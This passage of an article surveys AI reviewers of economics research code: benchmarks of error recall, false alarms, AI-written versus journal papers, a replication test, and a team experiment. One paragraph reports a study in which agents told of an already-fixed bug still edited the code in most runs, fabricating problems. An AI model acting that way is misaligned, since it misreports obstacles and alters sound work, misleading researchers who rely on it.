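- "Conditional" means that the researcher has to supply a fact or make a decision first.
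- "No" means that the problem requires analytical judgment, such as how to define the sample or which model to use, so the researcher has to resolve it.

The agent edits the code only after the researcher has chosen which problems to fix, and Git records the changes so that the researcher can reverse them.

Singh and colleagues tried the tool on a small invented project with three errors: a many-to-many merge, a forced removal of duplicates, and a comment that described standard errors as clustered by village when the code calculated another kind. The tool rated all three as serious and also found a file path that would work on only one computer. This is an easy test because the designers had these errors in mind.

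A reviewer that never opens the data can see that a merge is risky but not that it added 60 rows. In the lung disease trial where a recode reversed the treatment groups, the code would have looked fine to anyone who did not know which number stood for which group. This kind of review therefore works best alongside a log of the sample and frequency tables from the actual run.

### How many errors AI reviewers catch

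Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, built a benchmark called CRED to measure recall, the share of known errors that AI reviewers find in papers evaluating public policies. About 18 months earlier, the first reasoning models had a recall of around 30%. By February 2026 the best models found five in six errors, and in July OpenAI's Codex 5.6 Sol reached 99%. The lowest price for finding half of the errors also fell about 90-fold in a year.

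The 99% applies to papers with a single planted error. Recall was lower when a paper contained several, as a real pipeline easily might. The reviewers' confidence scores were too unreliable to show which papers did not need a human check. The benchmark can only test for the types of error on its list, which Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott expect to revise.

Recall also doesn't measure false alarms, so a reviewer that flagged every line would have perfect recall but be useless. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott studied false alarms separately, with an older model than the one that reached 99%, so the two results describe different reviewers. Even a low rate of false alarms adds up over many checks. If a tool makes 60 independent checks and each has a 5% chance of flagging sound code, a flawless script will trigger three false alarms on average and has a 95% chance of triggering at least one.

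The wording of the request may add to the problem. In another test, *Confident and Wrong* gave agents a report of a bug that had already been fixed. Every model still edited the code in 60% to 90% of runs. An agent told to "find the error in this script" may likewise produce one even if the script is correct. It is safer to ask whether the script contains an error, and not to let the reviewer edit anything.

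### Why two error rates are hard to compare

Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott also used an AI reviewer to check 1,000 economics papers that AI systems had written from start to finish between January and April 2026. *The Economist* and a research-checking firm called Refine arranged a parallel check of journal articles. Cowen (2026), in *AIs vs. humans in economics papers*, quotes the magazine's account of both:

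| | AI-written papers | Journal articles |
|---|---|---|
| Papers checked | 1,000 from one project | 100 chosen at random from those that five top economics journals accepted in the first nine months of 2026 |
| Reviewer | An AI reviewer | Several AI models, then a brief human check for serious errors |
| Papers with a serious error | 842 had at least one "severe" error | One in ten had at least one "grave" error |
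| Other results | No paper was free of errors | 4,158 issues in total |

The gap is so wide that the AI-written papers were probably worse, but these figures do not show how much worse, or that AI-written papers are eight times as likely to be seriously wrong. "Severe" and "grave" may not cover the same errors. The human check could have removed false alarms from the journal figure, but the account mentions no such step for the AI-written papers. The journal articles had also passed peer review, while the AI-written papers had not been through any equivalent selection.

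The journal check also produced about 42 issues per article, most of them less serious, such as questions of interpretation or a mismatch between the text and a table. After an AI review like this, an author still has to search the list for any that change the result.

### Ten known problems in one paper

A different kind of test uses a real paper with errors that a person has already found. Wiebe, in *Can AI do replications?*, took ten problems that he had identified in a 2021 study by the economist Enrico Moretti, which asks whether inventors produce more patents when they work in larger clusters. He gave two OpenAI models the paper and the relevant code, and asked about each result in turn. He also gave the paper and code to Refine, which reviews a whole document at once. He then graded each answer out of 10. These are seven of the ten problems:

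| Problem | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | Refine |
|---|---|---|---|
| The code did not sort by city before calculating changes, so it subtracted one city's value from another's | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Many-to-many merges gave different data on each run | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| The code used the previous row as the previous year, although some years were missing | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| A regression left out the separate terms for each group of cluster sizes | 1 | 10 | 1 |
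| The code filled only the second year of two-year gaps, and left out inventors who had moved | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| The code used the average cluster size instead of the most common one, and ignored the number of coauthors | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| The code added a tiny number before taking logarithms, and adjusted wrongly for coauthors | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| **Average of all ten problems** | **5.8** | **5.9** | **2.3** |

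The two OpenAI models had almost the same average but missed different things. Taking the better grade for each problem gives an average of 7.2, so using both would have helped a researcher more than choosing the better one. GPT-5.2 had found the missing regression terms in an earlier run, which suggests that a second run can help too.

The models did best on mistakes visible in a few lines of code, such as a missing sort. Both missed the incorrect adjustment for coauthors; finding it required tracing a variable back to another cleaning file. They also had trouble with conceptual mistakes, such as the claim that changing the length of the time periods would account for inventors who had stopped patenting.

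Wiebe graded the answers himself, and his test covers one paper. He checked for missed errors but not for false alarms. Refine was at a disadvantage because it is not designed to review code and users cannot direct it to a particular result. The models only read the code, whereas an agent that ran the cleaning script twice could have noticed directly that the data changed. Much stronger models have also appeared since.

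### People who review with AI help

A randomized experiment from 2024 did not find that people working with AI did better than people alone, as one might expect if each catches errors the other misses. Brodeur, Valenta, Marcoci and colleagues (2026) report it in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*. Brodeur also led the audit of 110 articles. The experiment assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams, most with about three members, and gave each team seven hours to reproduce a few results from a published social science study, look for coding errors and propose two further checks of the findings.

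Some teams were not allowed to use AI, while others could use ChatGPT as much as they liked. Members of the AI-led teams had to work through ChatGPT and were not allowed to read the article, code or data themselves.

| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
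| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

A major error was one that could affect the findings, such as a mistake in the main explanatory variable. Teams with AI help found fewer than half as many major errors as teams without it, a difference that is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.006). The differences in minor errors found between the human-only teams and the others could easily be chance. The AI-assisted teams were not significantly faster at reproducing the results. Teams with AI showed no sign of reporting more false errors, so their problem was mainly that they missed real ones.

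The 37% figure is out of date. The teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o through a chat window, and those models often lost track of files or failed to run the code. Newer agents work with the files directly and get most tasks of this kind right on SocSci-Repro-Bench.

Weak models that sent people in the wrong direction may explain only part of the result for AI-assisted teams. People may also have read the code less carefully because they expected ChatGPT to find the errors. A better model would not necessarily change that habit, though the habit would do less harm because the model would miss fewer errors. The experiment did not separate these explanations. Until somebody repeats it with current agents, a sensible precaution is for human reviewers to write down their own findings before opening the AI report.

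Journals and research teams will turn to AI review to save money. Brodeur and colleagues cite estimates of about $365 to reproduce one economics study and about $750 per article for the American Economic Association's data checks.

### What journals require

Leading economics journals have required replication packages for years, and Singh and colleagues report that more journals now require authors to share data and code. These rules apply whether a person or an agent wrote the code. In 2024, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, added that authors who use AI for data analysis should describe this in the methods section.

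Readers can learn from a disclosure that an agent worked on the analysis, but not which choices it made or changed. A replication package also doesn't have to show what the code did before an agent reorganized it. Cunningham complained in March 2026 that no journal required authors to report which software package produced an estimate, although readers can find this out if the code is public.

A journal's data editor who reruns a package cannot detect a change that an agent made before the authors produced their final tables. Authors can make such a change visible by depositing the original scripts along with the final version, a record of edits and a comparison of old and new outputs.
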